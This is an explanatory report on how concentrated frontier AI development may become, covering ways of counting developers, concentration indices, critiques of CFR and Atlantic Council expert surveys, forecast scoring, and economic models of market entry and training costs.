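# Expert forecasts of how concentrated frontier AI development will become

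## What is being forecast, and how to count the actors

Frontier AI development means building the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. A few companies do it today, almost all in the United States and China. Economists, foreign-policy specialists, AI researchers and forecasters have used opinion surveys, economic models, trends in computing power, expert panels and public forecasting platforms to estimate how many companies and states will be able to do it in five or ten years. Their answers differ widely, partly because they disagree about the future and partly because they count different things.

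A lot of policy depends on the number of frontier developers. A regulator can inspect each developer if there are four, but if there are forty it has to write rules for companies it may never have heard of. Competition limits how far any one company can raise prices or dictate terms to customers. An international agreement to slow down or to share safety tests binds only its signatories, so each additional state able to build frontier systems is another that has to sign. The gap between the leaders and the others also matters. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow closely on American work. The essay concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies without necessarily needing a deal with China. If so, a treaty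 may need fewer parties than there are capable states.

### Terms that are easy to run together

Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time, so the standard changes as systems improve. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a synthesis by 96 experts, similarly covers the most advanced general-purpose systems at the time of writing, meaning those that can do a wide variety of tasks. An actor is a company, state or other body that can build a frontier system independently. A start-up that downloads and adapts someone else's model does not qualify. Concentration means that few actors can build frontier AI, and diffusion is the spread of that ability to many. The skill needed to build last year's best model can spread to dozens of companies while the frontier stays as concentrated as before, so people who disagree about diffusion may be thinking of models from different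 years.

The ability to build frontier AI is also different from a share of use, a share of model releases, or control of the inputs. These can differ widely, as they do for China.

- Use: Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by an economist at the State University of New York, reports that Chinese models drew about 66 percent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models. These were open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download and run their trained parameters.
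- Releases: Chinese organizations put out 79 of the 164 models in Akimitsu's sample for 2025, or 48 percent.
- Inputs: about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has landed in China, against 72 percent in the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.
- Ability to build: the research organization Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and by between four and 14 months over the period.

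Someone who predicts that China will hold "a third of AI" in 2031 is therefore predicting a fall on two of these measures and a rise on the other two. Inputs are also an imperfect guide to ability. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage in computing power at about 16 to one, much wider than the shares above imply, but places the best Chinese models only about six months behind.

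### Three ways to count

The most direct method is to rank developers by their best model and count everyone within a stated distance of the leader, which requires a measure of capability. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations into its Intelligence Index, with equal weight on office work, coding, science and general ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale and gives harder tests more influence. Only differences between its scores are meaningful, because the zero point and units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scores 150.

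Those differences can be converted into time. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, on Epoch AI's estimate, so a gap of seven points is worth about six months. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, a lead of about seven weeks. On software engineering alone, Claude Fable 5.1 is ahead. The measurement error can be larger than the gaps of interest. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro, another OpenAI model, a score of 161 with a 90 percent interval from 158 to 170, a range equal to about ten months of progress at the current rate. Measurement error would therefore often determine which developers met a rule like "within two months of the leader". The scores may also be biased, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them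 to the benchmarks more aggressively, which would make them look closer to the frontier than they are.

Actors can also be counted with a compute threshold, which does not require test scores. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and the count covers the models, or their developers, above a fixed figure such as 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The rule is clear in advance and suits forecasts that extend trends in compute. But as chips get cheaper, more developers will cross a fixed threshold, even if only two of them can build the best model of the day. Setting the threshold relative to the largest training run so far fixes this, but the measure then becomes distance from the leader again. Both kinds of threshold also need figures that developers can keep private. For example, Epoch AI's table of models gives no training compute for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

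Economists usually prefer the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which takes account of how unequal the actors are. If actor *i* has a share $s_i$ of the total, then

$$\text{HHI} = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2.$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. Four companies with a quarter each give 2,500. Four companies with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent give 5,200, because squaring gives more weight to the largest share. A single company with the whole market gives 10,000, the maximum. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the numbers-equivalent, which is the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same value. It is 4 for the even split and about 1.9 for the uneven one, although both have four companies. In 2023, US competition agencies lowered the threshold for a highly concentrated market from 2,500 to 1,800.

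### One industry, many answers

Akimitsu applies the index to the AI industry and its supply chain. The last column below is calculated from his figures by division.

| What is divided up | Among | HHI | Equal-sized actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model use on OpenRouter, 20 July 2026 | companies | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Model releases, 2025 | developers | about 490 | about 20 |
| Model releases, 2026 to July | countries | about 5,539 | 1.8 |
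| Cloud infrastructure, 2025 | companies | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory chips, 2025 | companies | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging, 2025 | companies | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | companies | 10,000 | 1 |
| Gallium production, 2025 | countries | 9,804 | 1.0 |

So the same industry has the equivalent of about twenty equal developers, nearly nine equal companies, or fewer than two equal countries, and all three counts are valid. The release count is high partly because it treats every model alike, whether millions of people use it or nobody does. The usage figure is probably high as well. Akimitsu does not square the share of the small providers that OpenRouter groups together, so 1,149 is a lower bound on the index and 8.7 is an upper bound on the number of equal companies.

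The country figure of 1.8 needs more care, because it comes from a different year and from only 23 models. As a rough check, the squares of the 2025 shares of China (48 percent) and the United States (41 percent) add up to about 4,040, which is equivalent to at most 2.5 countries. That is higher than 1.8 but still far below twenty. Usage shares of 66 percent for China and 33 percent for the United States also give about 1.8. If only the models at the very front of Epoch AI's index count, the United States is the only country left.

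Other papers measure different units and get different numbers. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that the HHI for the market in language-model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent. This is equivalent to a change from about 2.2 equal firms to 4.8. The 2026 HHI is almost twice Akimitsu's usage figure. One likely reason is that people who use a routing service have already chosen to keep their options open. The paper labels its 2026 value "moderately concentrated", which fits the old threshold of 2,500, but the market is highly concentrated under the 1,800 threshold. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts business relationships instead of sales and finds about 27.6 equal organizations for AI models. Weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration, according to the paper.

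Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration rises steeply from the models back to the chips and raw materials. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, does about 90 percent of advanced packaging, and ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips. This does not by itself mean there will be few AI developers, since a sole supplier can sell to any number of them, but whoever controls the supplier can decide who gets to build. Akimitsu argues that the danger is losing access to an input rather than paying more for it, because a material like gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a large price rise would barely affect the total.

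These numbers come from a working paper by a single author, though he has published his data and code. The usage figure is a snapshot of one platform, and several of the chip figures are analysts' estimates. The release count uses "frontier" broadly, since 164 models in one year cannot all have been the most capable in existence. The rise in concentration from models to minerals also looks steeper than it is, because the model figures are for companies and the mineral figures are for countries. When both are measured by country, cobalt refining scores 6,241, not far above the 5,539 for model releases. The comparison with packaging and lithography is more reliable because all of those figures are for companies.

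### Who is at the frontier now

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index with 65 points, as Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second with 62 and gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60. If the frontier includes every model within five points of the leader, it has three developers: Anthropic, OpenAI and, only just, Google.

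By the same rule, there were two actors on October 27, when Anthropic had 58, OpenAI 57 and Google 50. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google then took the lead with Gemini 4 Carbon and lost it to Claude Fable 5.2. Changes to the test matter as much as changes to the models. When Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 of its index with version 5 in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, putting the open-weight model outside a five-point band. The amount of computation a model may use for each answer also matters. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI commentator Zvi points out that Fable 5.2 drops to 62 and loses its lead at one setting below its maximum.

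If the frontier includes every developer less than a year behind the leader, it has at least seven members: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu), is six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, which would still be within the year. DeepSeek's best model had the same score as GLM-5.3 in October. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks above both with 47 points, and Meta ranks above Moonshot. Alibaba is probably an eighth member. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists its Qwen4 Max as ninth for front-end programming in the last week of November on Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. Arena measures what users like, which is different from the measures above, and its general top ten that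 week had models from Google, Meta and Anthropic but none from OpenAI.

The count of actors on the same day is therefore either three or at least seven, depending on the rule. The count by country is one under the five-point rule and two under the one-year rule.

### How to score a forecast

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1, such as a 0.8 chance that at least five developers will be at the frontier on a given date. For a count, a forecaster can also divide the probability among possible answers, such as one or two developers, three to five, and six or more. No single outcome can prove a forecast of 0.8 wrong, since it leaves a 0.2 chance that the event will not happen. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration, the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events occur. About 80 percent of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster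 gives 0.8 happen. Calibration alone does not make forecasts informative, because someone who always gives the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

A scoring rule turns each forecast and its outcome into a number. Forecasters score best when they are both calibrated and give probabilities close to 0 or 1. The best known rule is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no question it is $(p-o)^2$, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question.

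The rule also gives people a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster really believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*. The score she should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so shading the number up or down can only hurt her.

A forecaster might have given, some years ago, a probability of 0.8 to the statement that at least five developers would be at the frontier at the end of November 2026. Her score depends on the question's resolution criteria, the rules fixed in advance for deciding how it turned out. If they used the one-year window, the statement was true and her score is 0.04. If they used the five-point band, it was false and her score is 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 she would have got with a forecast of 0.5.

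## Two surveys of foreign-policy experts

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked foreign-policy experts how concentrated they expected frontier AI to be in 2035. It collected 362 responses between April 30 and June 16, 2026, and published the results on July 30. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035* that 46 percent expected two to three actors to be capable of building frontier AI and 54 percent expected dozens. Only 10 percent chose answers near the middle of the scale.

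The experts agreed much more about governance, which over 80 percent expected to be fragmented. CFR had sketched four possible worlds by combining concentrated or diffused AI with coherent or fragmented governance. Few respondents expected either of the worlds with coherent governance. The answers to the two questions together imply that at least 26 percent expected concentrated AI with fragmented governance, and at least 34 percent expected diffused AI with fragmented governance. The experts were divided between these two worlds because they disagreed about the number of frontier developers.

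### What CFR asked

Respondents to CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, answered on a slider that ran from 0, labeled "Highly concentrated (2-3 actors capable of building frontier systems)", to 100, labeled "Widely distributed (dozens of actors with independent frontier development capacity)". The points in between are unmarked.

CFR also told respondents that the frontier will keep advancing and asked them to think about the most advanced systems of 2035. This was a good decision, because otherwise some respondents would have counted the spread of today's technology as diffusion.

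The missing labels cause more trouble, because someone who expects seven actors has no obvious place to put the slider. Suppose she takes "dozens" to mean 36 and the other end to mean 2.5. Seven is close to the concentrated end if she spaces the numbers evenly, but not far from the middle if each doubling moves the slider the same distance.

| Actors expected in 2035 | Slider position, even spacing | Slider position, even ratios |
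|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 26 |
| 7 | 13 | 39 |
| 10 | 22 | 52 |
| 20 | 52 | 78 |

The midpoint of the slider stands for about 19 actors on the first reading and between nine and ten on the second. A respondent who expects ten actors would therefore fall on the concentrated side under the first reading and the diffused side under the second. Other respondents may have used the slider to give a probability, so that 30 meant a 30 percent chance of wide diffusion. The slider had no markings, and CFR did not tell respondents which reading to use.

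The word "actors" is also ambiguous. A respondent who counts countries might say there are two today, and one who counts companies might say three or seven, depending on how far behind the leader a company can be and still count. Respondents who all expect no change by 2035 could therefore give different answers. The label at 100 adds the word "independent", which is hard to apply to an industry where one Dutch company makes all the most advanced lithography machines. In the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036*, Trisha Ray, a technology researcher at that think tank, says that no country can build everything AI requires by itself. On a strict reading, then, there are no independent actors. The scale also starts at two to three, so respondents who expect a single winner have no answer that fits their view.

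### From slider positions to two camps

CFR split the answers at 50 and described everyone below 50 as foreseeing two to three actors and everyone above it as foreseeing dozens, but those descriptions fit only the ends of the scale. A respondent who chose 45 was close to undecided, or perhaps expected eight or nine developers, but counts in the results as a forecast of "two to three". The figures show only that 54 percent of respondents placed themselves nearer to "dozens" than to "2-3".

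The majority is also fragile. If all 362 people answered the question, the two camps differ by about 29 people, so the majority would have disappeared if 15 of its members had crossed the midpoint. About 36 people, more than the gap, gave answers between 40 and 60, and CFR does not say how they divide between the camps. If all of them were on the diffused side, the other respondents favored concentration by 46 to 44 (as percentages of the full sample). If all were on the concentrated side, the others favored diffusion by 54 to 36.

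Sampling error gives another way to see this. For a random sample of 362 people, the usual 95 percent margin around a share of 46 percent is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.46 \times 0.54}{362}} \approx 0.051,$$

or about five points either way. The range from 41 to 51 percent includes a majority for concentration. CFR's respondents were volunteers from its own network and not a random sample, so the true uncertainty about what experts in general think is larger.

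Brandt and Segal give a mean of 32 and a median of 29 for governance but neither for capability, which makes their write-up harder to check. They may have left these out because the capability answers are bimodal, with one peak toward each end of the scale, so an average would fall where there are few respondents. They also omit the scores at the two peaks, which would have been useful because a group centered on 10 expects a very different world from a group centered on 35.

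The direction of the scale also changes. In the coding notes, 0 means concentrated and 100 means widely distributed, but Brandt and Segal count scores above 50 as concentration when they report a median of 67 for respondents aged 35 to 49. That median would be 33 on the scale respondents saw. They also reverse the governance scale. The questionnaire put coherent governance at 0, but they report a mean of 32 on a scale where higher scores mean more coherence, which indicates that most people expected little of it. CFR says it reversed its charts to make them easier to read, but anyone comparing the numbers with the questionnaire still has to work out which direction of the scale each number uses.

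### Is the split real?

About 10 percent of the answers fell between 40 and 60, half of what an even spread over the scale would produce. The question's design might have caused this dip, because vivid descriptions at the two ends of a scale, with nothing between them, encourage people to choose a side.

The governance question had the same format, a slider with a description at each end and no labels in between, and its answers formed one broad cluster around 30. So the format alone does not split people into two groups, which is some evidence of a real disagreement about capability. The evidence is not conclusive, because partly coherent governance is easy to imagine, while the middle of the capability scale requires people to guess what number lies halfway between "2-3" and "dozens".

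CFR has given two explanations for the split. Brandt and Segal mention disagreement over whether larger models will keep improving at the current rate, and different understandings of what diffusion means. CFR's shorter article on the main findings keeps only the first and contrasts people who expect frontier AI to stay expensive with people who expect it to become cheap. That explanation is plausible, but it is a guess, because the questionnaire contains no item about costs or scaling, and the only request for reasoning in its first section was about which of the four worlds would be most stable.

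CFR reports that 64 percent of respondents thought the Global South, roughly the countries outside the wealthy industrialized group, could benefit meaningfully only if developers moved to less resource-hungry AI. But none of the four mechanisms offered in the CFR questionnaire mentions smaller models. The closest is that AI becomes "accessible at low cost", which could happen even if three companies built every frontier model and sold access cheaply. The answer is therefore weak evidence of how many developers respondents expect.

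Respondents seem to have distinguished between the ability to build AI and the benefits of it. CFR reports that 68 percent expected productivity gains to go mainly to advanced economies or a small number of private actors. Even if everyone who expected concentrated capability gave that answer, about 22 percent of respondents would still have expected capability to spread but gains to be concentrated. This estimate assumes that the people who answered the later question split like the full group, since about a third of respondents stopped before reaching it.

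### Two questions that could have settled more

After the slider, CFR asked how confident people were in their estimate, with five options from "not confident" to "extremely confident". Brandt and Segal summarize the answers as "a high degree of epistemic humility" and discuss no figures. They also describe the same people as "opinionated", which seems to conflict with that summary. If the slider had recorded probabilities, humble respondents would have chosen scores close to 50, and few did. More likely, most people marked the outcome they thought most probable and then admitted that they could easily be wrong. In that case, a score of 90 may reflect only a weak hunch that there will be a large number of developers. Their commentary does not compare the two camps' confidence. A structured protocol would have asked each person for a range.

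The other question came later and offered named outcomes for 2035:

- a US-China duopoly far ahead of everyone else
- a US-China duopoly with several near-peer states
- "genuine multipolarity", with five or more actors at or near the frontier
- dominance by the United States, with China far behind
- dominance by China, with the United States far behind

Respondents could also give other answers. This question has options for people the slider leaves out, those who expect one dominant country and those who expect five to ten actors. But its second and third options overlap, because two leaders and three near-peers already make five actors near the frontier. The third option also refers to "actors", while the other four describe countries. The answers would still show whether people in the diffused camp expect dozens of developers or only more than four, but neither of CFR's two articles discusses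 them.

### Who answered

CFR emailed invitations to its individual and corporate members and to members of the Council of Councils, its network of foreign-policy institutes in other countries. Brandt and Segal say the results reflect the expectations of experts, not those of a representative sample of the population. They do not say how many people were invited, so the response rate cannot be calculated. Of the 362 responses, 237 covered every section and 119 covered only the first two, which contained the sliders and the events discussed below.

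Only 232 people gave information about themselves. Of these, 84 percent were in North America, 5 percent in Europe and 3 percent, about seven people, in East Asia and the Pacific. The results therefore include few views from China or its neighbors, though China is central to most of the questions. By profession, 28 percent worked in international relations or security and 17 percent in AI or computer science research. In a separate question about sector, 10 percent, about 23 people, said they worked for AI labs or infrastructure companies.

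On a scale from one to five, 39 percent of respondents rated their own familiarity with technical developments in AI at four or five, including 11 percent who chose five. For international relations and global governance, 73 percent chose four or five. Fifty-five percent used large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) every day at work.

So most respondents knew a lot about how governments behave and less about what it takes to build a frontier model. Their expertise may suit questions about treaties and nationalization better than a question that depends on the future price of training. According to the questionnaire, CFR collected the profiles to compare expert communities and regions. Comparing the AI researchers with everyone else would be the most informative for the capability question, even with only about 40 researchers. Brandt and Segal publish only a comparison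 by age for this question.

### The age split

Among 65 respondents aged 35 to 49, 61 percent expected concentration. The figure was 53 percent for 64 respondents aged 50 to 64, but only 32 percent for 95 respondents aged 65 or older. Weighting each group by its size gives

$$\frac{0.61 \times 65 + 0.53 \times 64 + 0.32 \times 95}{224} \approx 0.46,$$

the same as the share for the whole survey. People who gave their age thus seem to have answered much like those who did not, and missing profiles probably do not distort the comparison.

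Without the oldest group, the share expecting concentration rises to a majority of about 57 percent. If the three age groups are weighted equally, it is 49 percent. The main finding, that more than half of experts foresee diffusion, therefore depends on people over 64 making up 41 percent of those who gave their age. A survey of the same network with fewer retired or senior members could easily have found the opposite.

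The 29-point gap between the youngest and oldest of these groups is unlikely to be due to chance. If age made no difference, random samples of this size would show a gap that large about once in 5,000 tries. CFR asked about nine characteristics and might have reported whichever one showed the largest difference, but allowing for that raises the probability to only about one in 500.

But age does not explain most of the disagreement. Guessing "diffusion" for every respondent would be right 54 percent of the time, while guessing the majority view of each respondent's age group would be right 62 percent of the time. Every age group has a large dissenting minority, and the middle group is almost evenly split.

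The figures also don't show why older respondents expect more diffusion. They may remember computers and the internet spreading from a few institutions to everyone, or they may have nuclear proliferation in mind. They may also differ from younger respondents in profession or knowledge of AI, in which case age itself might not explain the difference. Or they may have read the slider differently. CFR could use its data to test some of these explanations by comparing older and younger respondents who are equally familiar with AI. The split is also no reason to favor the younger group's forecast, since it doesn't show which group forecasts better.

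### Events that would change their minds

CFR then listed seven events and asked how much each would shift respondents' estimates if it happened within three years. Brandt and Segal give these results for capability:

| Event | Effect chosen | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Major open-source release that matches frontier models | diffusion | over 65% |
| Global South coalition with shared computing power | diffusion | over 65% |
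| Nationalization of a leading AI lab | concentration | over 60% |
| Serious accident or security incident | concentration | over 60% |
| US-China conflict or acute crisis | concentration | 53% |
| Binding international treaty | concentration | 43% |
| Large protests against AI | minimal | 54% |

The treaty result surprised Brandt and Segal. They suggest that respondents were thinking of Cold War arms control, which tried to limit the number of nuclear powers. On that view, a treaty would restrict frontier AI to the countries that already have it. They also suggest that a US-China conflict would have its effect because both governments might invest more and guard their advances more closely. Respondents who expected protests to have any effect were divided, with 22 percent choosing concentration and 25 percent diffusion.

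Over 70 percent of respondents thought an accident would also make governance more coherent, so at least 30 percent must expect an accident to bring both concentration and more coherent governance. 53 percent expected a US-China conflict to make governance more fragmented. An accident and a conflict could therefore both reduce the number of developers but have opposite effects on governance.

The Global South result is less impressive than it looks, because the event respondents were asked about is close to diffusion by definition. In the questionnaire's scenario, a coalition builds shared computing infrastructure *and begins training frontier-class models* independently of the United States and China, which adds a new actor or at least a serious attempt at one. Oddly, the share choosing diffusion was not much higher. Some respondents may have doubted that the coalition would succeed, or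 thought that one more developer would hardly matter.

The open-source result has a different weakness. Some of the 65 percent may have been thinking about how widely frontier models would be used, rather than how many organizations would develop them. Downloading a released model does not make an organization a frontier developer, although the release might help rivals learn how to build the next one, and it would show that the model's own developer had reached the frontier.

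These answers also cannot produce a new estimate of concentration, because that would require knowing how likely the events are. CFR asked about the likelihood of only one of them, a binding treaty. That question had a deadline of 2035 instead of three years, and its answers ran from "very unlikely" to "very likely", with no numbers. If *D* is wide diffusion by 2035 and *E* is one of the events, a complete forecast needs all the terms in

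$$P(D) = P(D \mid E)\,P(E) + P(D \mid \text{not } E)\,\bigl(1 - P(E)\bigr).$$

Here $P(D \mid E)$ is the probability of diffusion if the event happens. Respondents indicated whether the event would move them up or down, and roughly how far, but didn't give a number for any of these probabilities. A respondent already at the concentrated end also has no room to move further that way, so she might report a minimal effect for nationalization even if she thinks it would guarantee concentration.

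### The Atlantic Council's survey

The Atlantic Council, another American think tank, runs a yearly survey about the world ten years ahead. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries. The survey ran from November 14 to December 5, 2025 (Atlantic Council, *The Global Foresight 2036 survey*, 2026). Forty-seven percent of respondents expected the United States to be the leading power in technological innovation in 2036, while 44 percent expected China and 5 percent the European Union.

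This near tie has little to do with the one in CFR's survey, because a respondent could give any of the Atlantic Council's three answers and belong to either of CFR's camps. The Atlantic Council asked who will be first, while CFR asked how many will be able to compete, and there can be a clear leader whether there are few competitors or many. Technological innovation is also much broader than frontier AI, since it includes fields such as batteries, biotechnology and robotics. Finally, the Atlantic Council asked about countries rather than companies, so the United States would come first whether five American companies were at the frontier or one had a monopoly.

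Earlier editions show that which country will lead and how many powers there will be are separate questions. *Welcome to 2034* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2024) found that 63 percent of 288 respondents expected the United States to be the dominant source of technological innovation and 73 percent expected a world with multiple centers of power, so at least 36 percent expected both. For military power, the survey compared the two answers directly. Of the respondents who expected American military dominance, 73 percent also expected a multipolar world, compared with 72 percent of the others, so the two answers were almost unrelated.

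Among the Atlantic Council's respondents, 91 percent chose the United States or China, so very few expect a third country to lead. If CFR's respondents hold similar views, those who expect dozens of frontier developers probably imagine most of them following closely behind American or Chinese leaders.

The two groups of respondents are also similar, which limits how far one survey can confirm the other. The Atlantic Council drew its respondents from its own network. About three-quarters were men, and a similar share were over 50. It lists 231 US citizens and one Chinese citizen among them. Its pool is more international than CFR's, but both are mostly older people from American policy circles.

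*Welcome to 2035* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share expecting American technological leadership fell from 63 percent in late 2023 to 58 percent a year later. In the latest edition it fell again, to 47 percent. Part of the fall may come from a change in the question. The earlier editions reported whether people thought the United States would be dominant in each field, and the latest one reports which power they thought would lead. The share of respondents who were American citizens also fell, from 60 percent to 52 percent, but that could account for at most eight of the 16 points, even if every American had named the United States and nobody else had.

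Other answers in the series have swung further. The share expecting China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years was 70 percent in late 2022, 50 percent in 2023, 65 percent in 2024 and 70 percent in 2025. The share expecting someone to use a nuclear weapon within ten years fell from 48 percent to 22 percent in one year. Ten-year prospects rarely change that much in a year, so the swings probably reflect recent news and differences in who replied. CFR has asked its question about frontier AI only once, and a shift of four points would have produced a tie.

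## The economic arguments on each side

Economists have worked out most of the possible reasons for the 46-to-54 split in CFR's survey. The argument for concentration is that frontier models cost more to train every year, so fewer companies can pay for them. The argument for diffusion is that matching any particular model becomes much cheaper soon after someone has built it. Both trends have held for more than a decade, and the disagreement is over which will determine the number of developers at the frontier.

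### How many developers the market can pay for

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, separate this fixed cost from the smaller cost of adapting the model to a particular field and the low cost of producing each answer. The company with the most customers can spread its training cost over the largest number of them, which economists call economies of scale. There are also economies of scope, because the same model can edit prose, check code and give health advice. Training costs are rising fast. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million and that spending on frontier training had grown 3.09-fold a year. If that growth continued, the computing for a single frontier model would cost about $350 billion in 2030.

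A textbook model of entry turns these costs into a number of firms. Identical developers each pay a fixed cost *F* to train a model and then compete in a market of size *S*. Each extra rival hurts a developer twice, because both its sales and its margin on each sale shrink in proportion to $1/(n+1)$, where *n* is the number of developers. Its profit before the training bill is therefore $m^2S/(n+1)^2$, where *m* reflects how much more than the running cost buyers will pay. New developers enter until this profit only just covers *F*, which gives

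$$n + 1 = m\sqrt{S/F}.$$

With *m* = 1 and a market 36 times as large as the training cost, there is room for five developers. If the training cost quadruples, there is room for two. If the market quadruples as well, the number returns to five. So rising costs do not reduce the number of developers as long as revenue keeps pace. Korinek and Vipra make the same argument in words and say it is unclear whether costs or revenue will grow faster.

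The number of developers the market can support grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of market size to training cost, so a forecast of "dozens" requires the market to grow much faster than the cost. Three developers need a market 16 times the training cost, and 36 developers need one 1,369 times the training cost. To get from three developers at the end of 2026 to 36 in 2035, the ratio would have to grow by about 64 percent a year, or about 40 percent a year if there were seven developers at the start. Staying at three only requires the market to grow as fast as the cost.

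Recent revenue figures favor the diffusion camp, though less than earlier ones did. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue had grown about 50 percent from the previous quarter, a pace that would multiply it roughly fivefold in a year, but quarterly growth had been 140 percent earlier in 2026. Training costs that grow 3.09-fold a year rise by about 33 percent a quarter. If the whole market's revenue grew more slowly than that, the number of developers it could support would start to fall. This comparison is rough, because one company's sales don't measure the whole market's growth and the cost trend comes from older models.

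Margins matter as much as market size. Halving *m* has the same effect as quadrupling the training cost, and several things are pushing *m* down. By Korinek and Vipra's figures, the best models in November 2024 were so similar that users preferred OpenAI's to fourth-placed Anthropic's only 57.7 percent of the time, and many observers thought prices barely covered running costs. If products are identical and companies compete only on price, the price falls to the running cost and no company recovers its training costs. Fierce competition today is therefore a reason to expect fewer developers later, unless investors keep covering the losses. Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early internet platforms, which lost money for years in the hope of dominating their markets, until a shake-out left one or a few survivors.

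The first few competitors matter most for customers. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) measures market power as one divided by the number of firms. This measure falls from 1 to 0.33 when a market goes from one firm to three, but only from 0.10 to 0.04 when it goes from ten to 25. The forecasts of the two camps in CFR's survey therefore differ more in how many developers there would be to regulate than in the prices customers would pay.

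### When a larger market does not help

The entry model treats the training cost as given, but developers choose how much to spend. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), a study of food and drink industries by the economist John Sutton, distinguishes exogenous costs, which technology sets, from endogenous costs, which companies raise to win customers. A salt producer needs a plant of a certain size, which is an exogenous cost, and a larger market has room for more plants. Soft-drink makers' advertising is an endogenous cost. When a market with endogenous costs grows, winning it is worth more, so the leading companies spend more and the cost of competing rises.

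Suppose each developer has to spend a fixed fraction *k* of the market's size to stay competitive, so that $F = kS$. The market size then cancels out of the entry formula:

$$n + 1 = m/\sqrt{k}.$$

If *k* is 1/36, the market supports five developers whether it is worth $10 billion or $10 trillion. The number would not reach dozens even if revenue kept pace with training costs for decades.

AI training fits this description well. Developers know roughly how much a model improves with more computing power, so they can spend more to raise quality, much as a soft-drink maker spends more on advertising. Their spending has risen with their expectations. *After the AI Crash* (2026) puts the planned capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at about $700 billion for 2026, several times what they spent in 2021. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record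 $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Part of this money will pay for running models rather than training them, so these figures overstate the fixed cost.

Sutton's mechanism depends on customers switching to the best product, and many businesses don't. Bloomberg Opinion cites a September 2026 survey of 200 companies in which cheaper open-weight models accounted for more than a third of business use, up from 23 percent a year earlier. Microsoft and Meta, both large customers of Anthropic, have moved some of their internal work from Claude to their own models to save money. If most buyers settle for a model that is good enough, outspending rivals attracts fewer customers, and the race may slow down.

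Open-weight releases can spread the use of AI widely and still reduce the number of companies that can afford to build the next frontier model. Customers who choose a cheap open-weight model take revenue away from the companies trying to build the best one, which makes frontier development harder to fund.

### Leads that could grow by themselves

A lab with better internal models than its rivals can use them to write code and run experiments faster, which may let it build still better models sooner. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and think it could end in a monopoly unless further progress becomes harder too quickly.

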